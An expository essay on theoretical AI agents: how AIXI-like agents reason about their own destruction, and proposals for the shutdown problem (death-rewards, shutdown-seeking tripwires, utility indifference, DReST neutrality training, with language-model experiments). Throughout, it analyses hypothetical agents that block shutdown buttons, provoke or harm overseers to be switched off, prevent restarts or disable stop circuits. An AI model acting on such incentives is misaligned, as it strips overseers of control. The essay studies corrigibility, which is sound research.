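A robot can learn from a brief disturbance to its computer because its percepts continue afterward, whereas crushing the computer ends them. Suppose an engineer holds a magnet near the circuits, and the robot's arm moves left although its decision rule selected right. The robot's later percepts contain evidence that something physical came between the choice and the movement. Cole Wyeth uses the term "action corruption" for cases like this, where the motors carry out a different action from the one the decision rule selected.

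Wyeth has proposed a small change to AIXI that lets it use this evidence. An agent that had seen harmless tampering corrupt its actions could infer that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. It would learn that its body carries out its choices, but it still couldn't represent the idea that its body makes them.

### Moves the agent would not have made

Hutter defined AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward. This definition determines what AIXI does after any history it could produce, but not after a history that contains an action it would never have chosen. Theorists usually extend the definition so that AIXI updates on the whole history, including that action, and takes the best action from there.

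Wyeth compares this agent to someone in an armchair who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The watcher saw which buttons the friend pressed, so he learns nothing new about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. If electrodes in AIXI's computer made it act badly, it would treat those actions like the friend's mistakes and would not expect the electrodes to interfere with its next action. Wyeth reports that he and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they noticed they had made different assumptions about how the agent behaves after such histories.

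Wyeth's modified agent ignores the record of its past actions and recomputes them from its percepts. It works out which action AIXI would have chosen on the first step, then after the first percept, and so on up to the present. The resulting list of actions is a*(e), where e is the list of percepts so far. The agent then takes the action AIXI would take after a history that combines a*(e) with e.

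The agent selected the actions in a*(e), so the calculation recovers its selections regardless of what its motors did. If the camera shows the arm, the percepts also show what the motors did. The recalculation doesn't put the agent in a harder class of incomputable problems than AIXI, though an approximation takes about t times as long to settle after t steps.

### A magnet near the computer

Suppose the robot sorts parcels. Pushing a parcel in the direction on its label gives a reward of 1, and pushing it the other way gives 0. Whenever the magnet is near, the arm does the opposite of what the decision rule selects. The table covers parcels labelled "right".

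| Situation | Rule selects | Arm pushes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, no magnet | Right | Right | 1 |
| Either agent, first time with the magnet | Right | Left | 0 |
| Standard agent, later, with the magnet | Right | Left | 0 |
| Modified agent, later, with the magnet | Left | Right | 1 |

The standard agent's history records a push to the left, followed by the usual reward for a wrong push. Nothing in that history is surprising, so the agent selects "right" again and fails again. The modified agent calculates that it selected "right" and observes that its arm went left. Once it has learned the rule, it selects the opposite of the push it needs.

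### The corrupted policy and the extended environment

Wyeth describes the tampering with a rule f. If the policy selects action a, then f(a′ | a, past) is the probability that the motors carry out a′, where "past" means the earlier percepts and the actions the motors carried out. Combining f with a policy π gives the corrupted policy f∘π:

(f∘π)(a′ | past) = the sum over all actions a of f(a′ | a, past) × π(a | past).

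One can also count the tampering as part of the environment. The extended environment μ_f takes the selected actions as its input, corrupts them according to f and passes the results to the original environment μ. Let μ(e ‖ a′) be the probability that μ returns the percepts e when the motors carry out the actions a′. Then

μ_f(e ‖ a) = the sum over all action sequences a′ of μ(e ‖ a′) × f(a′₁ | a₁, past) × … × f(a′_t | a_t, past).

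Wyeth's theorem is that each sequence of percepts is as likely for the modified agent with corrupted actions in μ as for ordinary AIXI with uncorrupted actions in μ_f.

The proof starts with the probability that the corrupted agent receives particular percepts e and makes particular movements a′. This is μ(e ‖ a′) times the product of the corrupted policy's probabilities for each movement. Each of those probabilities is a sum over possible selections, but the modified agent selects a*(e) with certainty, so only one term of each sum remains. This leaves μ(e ‖ a′) times a product of f's probabilities, with a*(e) as the selections. Summing over all possible movements a′ gives μ_f(e ‖ a*(e)) by definition. Ordinary AIXI in μ_f would also select a*(e) with certainty, so it would receive e with the same probability.

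Since the rewards are part of the percepts, the two agents also have the same expected reward. Wyeth concludes that the modified agent deals optimally with any corruption that a program can compute. "Optimally" means as well as AIXI would do in μ_f, which AIXI has to learn from the actions it tries.

### From the magnet to the anvil

Suppose the magnet was near on ten of the robot's first 100 steps, and its arm went the wrong way on exactly those ten. One hypothesis is that the magnet reverses actions, and another is that the arm fails at random on 10% of steps. This pattern of failures has a probability of 1 under the magnet hypothesis and 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰, or about 8 in a million billion, under the random one. Even if the magnet hypothesis took 20 more bits to describe, the odds would be more than 100 million to 1 in its favor.

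The engineers might also heat a chip or loosen a wire. The shortest explanation of all these disturbances may be that the circuits carrying out the robot's actions obey the same physics as everything else in the hall. If the robot has learned what anvils do to other objects, it can predict that an anvil falling on those circuits would permanently corrupt its actions.

In the earlier example, the robot left the anvil alone if it thought its percepts were more than about 3.8% likely to end. The same threshold applies to permanent corruption if the reward would then be 0 forever. If a robot with a damaged computer would still push half its parcels the right way by luck, corruption would be worth 5 instead of 0, and the threshold would rise to about 7.4%.

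### Doubts about the inference

If the laws of physics determine its arm's movements whether or not anyone tampers, the robot might instead conclude that its selections never have any effect. Wyeth replies that this hypothesis predicts the movements less well than the hypothesis that the arm obeys the selections. Suppose a physical model of the circuits predicts each undisturbed movement with probability 0.9, while the hypothesis that the arm obeys predicts it with certainty. After 100 undisturbed steps, the odds in favor of the second hypothesis have grown by a factor of about 38,000. Wyeth concludes that the agent would believe it has free will exactly when it does.

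This reply assumes the agent knows its own choices exactly, which a real robot might not. The robot would run an approximation of AIXI that improves with more computing power. With a faster processor, it might recompute its old choices, get better answers and mistake its earlier errors for corruption. It might then seek more computing power to reduce the corruption. Wyeth raised this possibility but couldn't prove it, because the approximations may not converge steadily. He accepts that an agent may find it harder to foresee the effects of gaining computing power than of losing it, but only the loss matters for the anvil problem.

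The engineers also have to tamper in enough different ways, and do it safely, before the robot's arms are strong enough for it to hurt itself. If they only ever used magnets, the robot could explain everything with the rule "magnets reverse actions", which wouldn't help it predict the danger of anvils. Wyeth suspects that the robot needs to see interference with its own actions to learn about its physical nature, and that noticing that computers exist isn't enough.

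Seeing its arm helps the robot, but the theorem doesn't require this. The parcel robot could discover the reversal from its rewards alone. Wyeth thinks people may resemble the modified agent, because we hear our words and see our hands move, and may only reconstruct the choices behind them afterwards. He doesn't claim that this argument is rigorous.

The robot does need an accurate memory of its percepts, since it recomputes its selections from them. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. If a magnet changed the stored pictures, the robot's recomputed selections would be wrong. They show that in some environments, an agent with such a memory can behave optimally only by acting at random.

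The weakest step in the argument is the one from corrupted actions to the end of percepts. In every case of harmless tampering, the motors did something and another percept arrived. The robot would naturally extrapolate that it could lose control of its arm but would still see the hall. As with the AIXI that controlled ten machines, this gives it a reason to protect its computer only if losing control would reduce its reward. Wyeth writes only that the corruption might bring zero reward forever.

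### Predicting actions and percepts together

Another approach is to let the agent's hypotheses predict its own actions. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, which treats the history of actions and percepts as one sequence. One candidate program might simulate the hall and the robot's computer, and output the robot's actions as well as its percepts. Such a program could represent an accident after which both the actions and the percepts stop.

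Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a hypothesis in which the anvil is fatal and the agent drops it 1% of the time, and 10% to one in which the anvil is harmless and the agent drops it half the time. To evaluate dropping the anvil, Joint AIXI first updates on having dropped it. The weights become 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability that the anvil is fatal falls to about 15%, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave it at 90%.

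This is a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. In this example, the evidential rule makes the agent less cautious just as it considers the dangerous action.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn an environment where each percept is a single bit that copies the agent's last action. This weakness comes from Solomonoff's unnormalised predictor, which can miss equally simple patterns. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives them stays above a fixed positive amount. An adversary has to choose these actions, and no program can compute them. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever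 choose such actions itself.

Normalisation repairs this failure for deterministic environments that keep producing percepts. Whether it also does so for environments that involve chance is an open question. Normalisation has a drawback for an agent that needs to foresee its own end, because it removes the missing probability that could have represented the end of the percepts. The agent could then represent its end only as a death-state.

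### An agent that predicts itself separately

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It estimates the value of each action by predicting its later behaviour from its past behaviour, then takes the action with the highest value. AIXI instead assumes that it will always act optimally in future.

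Suppose the parcel robot has practised in two rooms and must now choose one permanently. Each correct push earns 3 in the first room and 1 in the second, but a magnet in the first room reverses every action. With γ = 0.9, standard AIXI expects a discounted total of 30 from the first room, chooses it and gets nothing. Self-AIXI has learned that it pushes parcels the wrong way whenever it sees the magnet, so it chooses the second room and gets 10. Wyeth's modified agent chooses the first room, reverses its selections and gets 30. Self-AIXI can therefore foresee that damage will make it act badly, but it can't work around it.

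The anvil problem would be harder for an agent whose hypotheses about its environment are independent of its hypotheses about its own policy. If a robot learns from other machines that anvils destroy circuits, that knowledge is part of its model of the environment. A hypothesis about its own policy would have to describe the same law again in full.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI if it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that after any single action it would not normally take, its value falls short of the best possible value by not much more, on average, than it usually does. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove this assumption by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. They also introduce AIQI, an agent that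 directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without a model of the environment.

Random actions are dangerous if one of them is fatal. With ten actions and a 1% chance of acting at random, the robot drops the anvil by accident with probability 0.001 per step, so it has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. This doesn't affect Kim and Lee's proof, because their theory includes only endless histories and compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. A robot stuck in a death-state with zero reward meets this standard, since no policy could do better from there. Catt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents meeting certain strong standards of long-run optimality are certain to die.

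AIQI would also cope poorly with tampering. When another policy controls its actions, AIQI can learn the value of each action assuming that this policy will stay in control. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fail to find a good policy in settings where AIXI would succeed.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Like ordinary AIXI, Joint AIXI can't consider a hypothesis that contains an exact copy of the agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) removed this limitation with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and it gives some answers at random, which prevents contradictions. With a reflective oracle, AIXI can consider worlds in which a computer runs AIXI.

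Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because algorithms can approximate one such oracle in the limit. But many reflective oracles exist, and Wyeth sees no obvious reason to prefer one of them. An agent could also have an exact model of the computer that runs it without believing that this computer is making its present choice. For example, a robot could predict exactly what an anvil would do to its computer and still think that the computer belonged to an identical robot.

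*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective oracles with joint prediction. Its agents consider "universes", each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings. The prior favors universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. The agent therefore learns something about similar agents when it learns about itself, and vice versa.

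The paper applies this idea to games. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI system, each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent in this framework expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The same reasoning might help with the anvil. AIXI treats its twin's destruction as an ordinary event on its camera, but an agent that thinks one short rule generates both its own actions and its twin's has some reason to expect that what destroyed its twin would destroy it too. The paper doesn't prove that the reasoning extends to destruction. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, likewise combines reflective oracles with an evidential way of choosing actions.

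Joint prediction can also leave out what would happen under sequences of actions the agent never takes. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If a reading is right 80% of the time, one reading after a reset makes the agent 80% sure of the bit, two matching readings about 94% and three about 98%. The agent could leave the bit alone for any number of steps, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But a controller that always resets the bit after leaving it alone at most twice reaches only a few levels of confidence, so a model of what the controller and environment actually do together can be finite.

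The finite model contains no prediction about leaving the bit alone for ten steps. Similarly, a model of a robot that never drops the anvil can be complete without predicting what the anvil would do if dropped. An agent that learns to predict its own life perfectly may therefore learn nothing about the action that would end it.

### An agent that the world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment. In their earlier model of the survival agent, an external computer ran the agent's code. In the new model, the environment runs the code and can alter both it and the agent's memory. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent's program is part of the world and that the world computes it.

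The designers choose only the agent's initial program, up to some maximum length. From then on, the environment determines what happens to those bits. Orseau and Ring define the value of a history of the agent's bits, π₁ to π_{t−1}, as

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = the sum over all possible π_t of ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)].

Here ρ is the designers' model of the world, u is a utility function, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, so it doesn't need a rule for what happens when percepts stop. A destroyed agent is another arrangement of bits, which u scores.

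Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells, and part of it is a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program avoids them for as long as possible. The designers could instead base utility on the number of live cells in the whole grid. An agent might then do best by sacrificing itself, because utility continues to accumulate after it is destroyed.

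In this model, the designers don't have to teach the agent that it can die. If ρ describes anvils correctly, the best initial program will take them into account, even if it contains no explicit representation of its utility function or of death. But the model doesn't specify how to find this program, where the agent's boundary lies, or what counts as its death once its bits have moved or changed. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

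Agents that reason about their future selves in this way can also put off an important task forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that simple ways of letting an agent trust its successors can cause this. The agent doesn't act today because it is sure that its successor will act tomorrow, and the successor reasons the same way. A known last step would prevent this, because the final successor would have nobody to leave the task to.

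### A theory in which death is the worst outcome

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) identifies an agent with its program. A hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The agent locates itself in the world by working out which inputs the universe runs its program on. If an anvil crushes the only computer that runs the program, the universe stops running it, and the agent can represent this without imagining a final percept.

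Kosoy and Appel's criticism of ordinary agents is relevant to the extra code that a program needs to extract percepts from a simulated world. They argue that AIXI assigns too much probability to something strange happening after an event that is simple in terms of AIXI's percepts. For example, "all the pixels turn black" is easy to describe, so a hypothesis in which the world changes at that point needs few extra bits. But the pixels may have turned black only because someone threw a towel over the camera.

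The theory requires infra-Bayesian sets of probabilities instead of single ones. Kosoy explains that if an agent already knows the result of a program, it can't meaningfully ask whether the universe is running it. For example, someone who asks whether the universe is computing 2 + 2 will always get the answer yes.

The theory also limits what an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, the agent's loss, which it tries to minimise, must never increase when the universe runs more computations. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about its own experience of being in a red room or a green room. The universe may run its program in neither room, in one of them or in both. Losses of 10 for neither, 8 for red only, 3 for green only and 2 for both would be allowed, but a loss of 12 for red only would not, because the agent would then prefer not to exist.

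For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore always the worst outcome. Unlike AIμ, which seeks death if all its rewards are negative, such an agent won't seek death under any choice of numbers. It is protected by a restriction on its preferences, not by anything it has learned about anvils.

A commenter asked how the theory could describe human preferences, since people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, and later called this the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. A designer who wanted a robot to accept shutdown rather than cause a disaster would face the same restriction if the robot cared only about its own experiences.

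## What value should a designer give to the end?

A designer can give the end of a percept stream a value other than zero. A robot working alone in a mine should protect itself from accidents, but one working among people should also let them switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

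The designer can give the end a fixed value, make it better than continuing, or make it exactly as good. A newer proposal is to train the agent to have no preference between streams of different lengths.

### A death-reward chosen by hand

The most direct method is to add a death-state to the agent's model and choose its reward, d. If the designer then adds the same constant to every reward, including d, the value of every policy changes by the same amount, so the shift no longer changes what the agent does.

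The designer can also use d to set how much risk the agent accepts. In the earlier gamble, an agent with a safe reward of 1 per step could give up that reward for one step to take a chance at 5, with probability p of ending its stream. With a death-reward of d, the gamble is worth 14(1 − p) + 10dp, and the agent accepts it when p is below 4/(14 − 10d).

| Death-reward per step, d | Highest risk the agent accepts |
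|---|---|
| −100 | 0.4% |
| −10 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 80% |
| 1 | Any risk short of certainty |

This works best when the designer knows what losing the agent would cost. Suppose a replacement robot costs the equivalent of 20 units of reward and could take over the work at once. The end should then be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so d should be −1, and the robot would accept risks of up to 17%.

The main objection is that a fixed number can't suit every ending. A robot that strongly avoids falling anvils because d is −100 will avoid its off switch just as strongly. The designer could give authorised shutdowns a separate death-state with a reward of 1 per step, matching what the robot expects from continuing. But if the robot then finds work that brings 3 per step, it will have an incentive to stay on, and if its reward from work drops to 0.5, it will have an incentive to get itself switched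 off.

A very low death-reward could also make AIXI go to great lengths to avoid harmless situations. The designer would have to assign all the missing probability in AIXI's hypotheses to the death-state. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that some of this probability is missing only because predictors have failed. If so, AIXI would treat situations that those predictors don't cover as risks of death.

### Making the end attractive

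An agent whose rewards are all negative has a reason to end its stream as soon as it can. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a "tripwire", a safeguard that stops an AI system when it becomes dangerous. Once the agent is competent enough to destroy itself, it does so instead of improving itself further. Nobody has to specify or enforce a condition, whereas other tripwires rely on an explicit one that a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative, and warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

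Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop this idea by proposing an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, in an environment that prevents this until the agent acquires a dangerous ability. For example, designers worried about hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes, then offer the agent access to the safe in return for useful work. An agent that learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off.

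Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computer usage below some threshold, and that it suits any kind of work. It should also make the agent less likely to keep securing its goal after reaching it. An agent told to make at least 1,000 paperclips may keep making more in case it has miscounted, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything more.

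Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 on every step, with γ = 0.9, and its owners promise to switch it off after five steps of work. Working is worth −4.10 and refusing to work is worth −10, so the robot works. But if its owners would switch it off after one step because it had started breaking things, breaking things is worth −1. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warn in *Corrigibility* that an agent that values shutdown highly enough, and can't press the shutdown button itself, might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it.

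A penalty for breaking things can help. In this example, a penalty above 3.10 makes the robot prefer to work, and one above 9 would be enough however long the job was. But the robot can only receive the penalty with a percept. If it can cause an explosion that destroys its own computer at once, no percept follows, and the explosion is worth 0 however many people it harms. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent with access to a bomb might do this. Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties are a good general remedy, because they give an agent a reason to search for harmful methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

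Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent would usually do better to attempt shutdown directly than to overpower people first, since people might stop it. If people noticed the agent trying to overpower them, they could also let it shut down. This would end the immediate danger, but an agent that could foresee this response would know that threatening people was a quick way to be switched off.

The agent may also care about what happens after it is switched off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) worry that such an agent would do serious harm to prevent anyone from ever switching it back on. If the robot in the example expects a 50% chance of being restarted and resuming its penalties forever, and discounting stops while it is off, then being switched off is worth −5 instead of 0. The robot would accept an immediate penalty of up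 to 5 to make a restart impossible.

Training could also give the agent the wrong goal. If its designers reward it for pressing a shutdown button, it may learn to value pressing the button. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards might avoid this, because the agent would then gain by ending its stream of percepts.

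The tripwire is most useful if the agent's easiest way to stop is quick and harmless. It is most dangerous if the agent can hurt people before it can reach its own switch, because hurting them may then be its easiest way to stop.

### Making the end worth as much as continuing

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. The system would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the system indifferent to the detonation, so that interfering brings it no benefit.

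Soares and colleagues analyse a simple version of this idea. The agent acts once, its programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, the agent's ordinary utility function scores the result. If they do, a different function gives a high score for shutting down and a low score for anything else.

Suppose a robot's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The robot can reduce this chance to 10% by blocking the button or raise it to 90% by provoking its programmers. Either action lowers the value of its work by 1, but only if nobody presses the button.

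| Score for shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot blocks the button if the score is too low and provokes a press if it is too high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. In this example, the robot leaves the button alone for any score between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduced the value of its work by only 0.1, the range would shrink to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. Soares and colleagues set the score to the most the agent could achieve without a press, which is 10 here.

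The value of continuing can change, so the compensation has to change with it. A later article, also called *Utility indifference*, defines a term

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y],

where U_X is the agent's ordinary utility and U_Y its utility after a press. The agent receives θ in addition to U_Y, so the best it can do after a press is worth the same as the best it could have done without one. If continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, θ is 10. If the robot then finds work worth 30, θ rises to 30.

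To make an agent indifferent between continuing and dying, the death-reward has to be (1 − γ)V per step, where V is the value of continuing. If V is 10 and γ is 0.9, the death-reward is 1. An agent that expects −1 per step forever also gets −1 per step after the end, so it has no reason to seek death. A reward shift changes V and the death-reward together, so the agent stays indifferent.

But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose the robot finds a loose wire in its stop circuit, and fixing it would reduce its reward by 0.1. If the circuit works, a press brings shutdown and compensation, worth 10. If the circuit is broken, a press does nothing and the robot continues working, which is also worth 10. The robot would therefore only lose reward by fixing the wire, and it would even remove the wire for a gain of 0.01.

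Thornley and colleagues add that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. Suppose the robot is carrying a heavy load up a ladder and knows that someone is about to press the button. It won't climb down first, because θ compensates it for any utility it would lose by falling after the press. The designer would have to give it separate reasons to prepare for a safe shutdown and to maintain the circuit.

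*Utility indifference* also explains that researchers now consider this form of θ flawed, because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein against putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. One possible problem is that the compensation increases when shutdown looks bad. If the robot could make its designers believe that shutting down was worth −5 when it was worth 0, they would set θ at 15, and the robot would gain 5 from a press.

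### No preference between different lengths

Indifference depends on an exact match between two values. If shutdown and continuing are equally good, a small improvement to continuing makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes that the agent should have no preference between a short stream and a long one, even after one of them improves. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. The agent may prefer a short life with two coins to an equally short life with one, but it has no preference between either of these and any longer life.

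Thornley and colleagues say an agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose an agent prefers a short life with two coins to a short life with one, but lacks a preference between either of these and some long life. No single utility score can represent this agent, because both short lives would have to score the same as the long one, and therefore the same as each other.

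To train agents this way, the researchers use a reward function called DReST. The agent plays a series of short games in identical surroundings and can't tell which game of the series it is in. In game i, a coin of value c brings a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier games in the series in which the agent chose a life of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the greatest total value of coins it could collect in a life of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

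Suppose there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long life in seven of ten games. An even split would be five of each. With λ = 0.9, the rewards of another long life are multiplied by 0.9^(7 − 5) = 0.81, and those of a short life by 0.9^(3 − 5) ≈ 1.23.

The agent would do best to alternate between lengths, but it can't because every game looks the same to it. In a series of two games, an agent that always chooses the long life and collects every available coin gets 1 + 0.949 = 1.949. An agent that chooses at random gets 1 in the first game, then 0.949 if it repeats its choice or 1.054 if it doesn't, averaging 2.001 in total. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one game, every policy that maximizes expected return chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

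The researchers tested this in small grids. In the main one, a game ends after four steps, but the agent can add four more by pressing a button. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game and one worth 3 in the long game. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured usefulness as the fraction of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. They measured neutrality as the randomness of that choice, from 0 if the agent always chose the same length to 1 if it chose each equally often.

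| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents. In another grid, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. This suggests that designers needn't know m exactly, although a neutrality score of 0.5 still allows a split of about 89 to 11.

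In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them in grids they hadn't seen before. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. Ordinary agents had been more useful in the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

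### From random choice to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses lengths at random will not also resist shutdown at random if it meets a further condition, called Neutrality. Under this condition, the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of an early shutdown. Its work is worth 4 if it stops early and 8 if it stops late, for an average of 6. By giving up 1 unit of that value, it can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. Its work is then worth 3 or 7, for an average of 6.6. An agent that maximises expected value makes this trade because it raises the average. A neutral agent compares outcomes with the same shutdown time, and it rejects the trade because 3 is less than 4 and 7 is less than 8.

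Thornley and colleagues argue that POST makes this behavior likely in advanced agents that meet some other conditions. An agent that chose at random between lengths but gave something up to change the probability of each length would be like someone who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. The argument also assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown. If it didn't have to, Neutrality alone wouldn't prevent resistance.

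In a revised account of their work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues describe a direct test with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts in which each option had a definite length. They then gave the models 500 prompts with a choice like the robot's, where influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible length.

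| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

These results are encouraging for models trained only on options with definite lengths. But a model that picks options according to these probabilities would still give something up to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time. The researchers also read the answer probabilities directly, so the test doesn't show what a model would do in a long task with real controls.

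In control prompts where influencing shutdown also improved the score for each length, Qwen favored influencing it, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended to avoid it, so it may have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown at all. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, training reduced how often it influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality can lead an agent to forgo an unlimited amount of useful work. If a short life offers one coin and a long life offers 1,000, a neutral agent that chooses evenly between them collects 500.5 on average, although it could collect 1,000 every time. It still gets the highest usefulness score because the measure compares it only with agents that chose the same length. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he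 will be better off not having paid. The dodger ignores how paying affects his chance of jail, just as the agent ignores how the button affects how long it can work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, because they behave like agents who are certain that they can't affect the length of their lives. How much usefulness an agent loses by being neutral therefore depends on its job. A neutral robot can sort parcels well without trying to influence when its shift ends. But if a flat battery counted as the end of its stream, it wouldn't recharge merely to last longer. To make it recharge, its designer would have to treat a flat battery as a bad event within a life of the same length.

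Thorstad also questions whether designers need to accept this drawback, because a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would cause harm. Suppose the end is worth 0 and continuing is normally worth 10, but an urgent request persuades a robot that there is a 20% chance of a disaster worth −100. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot shuts down. Thornley and colleagues reply that proposals of this kind require the agent to already have the user's interests as its goal. They want neutrality to work even if the agent has learned the wrong goals.

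Neutrality doesn't settle what happens when an agent builds other agents. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee about this, because an agent might build helpers if they improved its results for every length. The reply adds that exact copies would also be neutral. It also argues that people would have a good chance of noticing any helpers, because a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide them just to avoid an early shutdown.

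### When the agent mispredicts its end

Each of these designs changes how the agent values an end that it predicts, and they fail in different ways if the agent doesn't predict it. Suppose that pressing a button ends a robot's stream, but the robot wrongly expects either its usual rewards to continue or blank pictures and a reward of 0 forever. The table assumes that the robot otherwise expects a reward of 1 per step, or −1 in the design that makes the end attractive. The indifferent robot also expects a single reward of 10 on shutdown, which its designers calculated knowing that the stream would end.

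| Design | Predicts the end correctly | Expects its usual rewards to continue | Expects blank pictures and zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-reward of −10 per step | Strongly resists the press | Has no reason to resist | Resists less strongly |
| Attractive end | Seeks the press | Has no reason to seek it | Seeks the press |
| Indifference | Doesn't interfere | Seeks the press for the extra payment | Doesn't interfere |
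| Neutrality | Doesn't pay to interfere | Doesn't pay to interfere | Pays to prevent the press |

The last column matters most for neutrality. An ordinary agent treats a missing percept exactly like a death-state with zero reward, but a neutral agent doesn't. If a neutral agent expects blank percepts forever after being switched off, shutdown doesn't shorten its stream. The two possible streams then have the same length, one with rewards and one without, and POST allows the agent to prefer the one with rewards.

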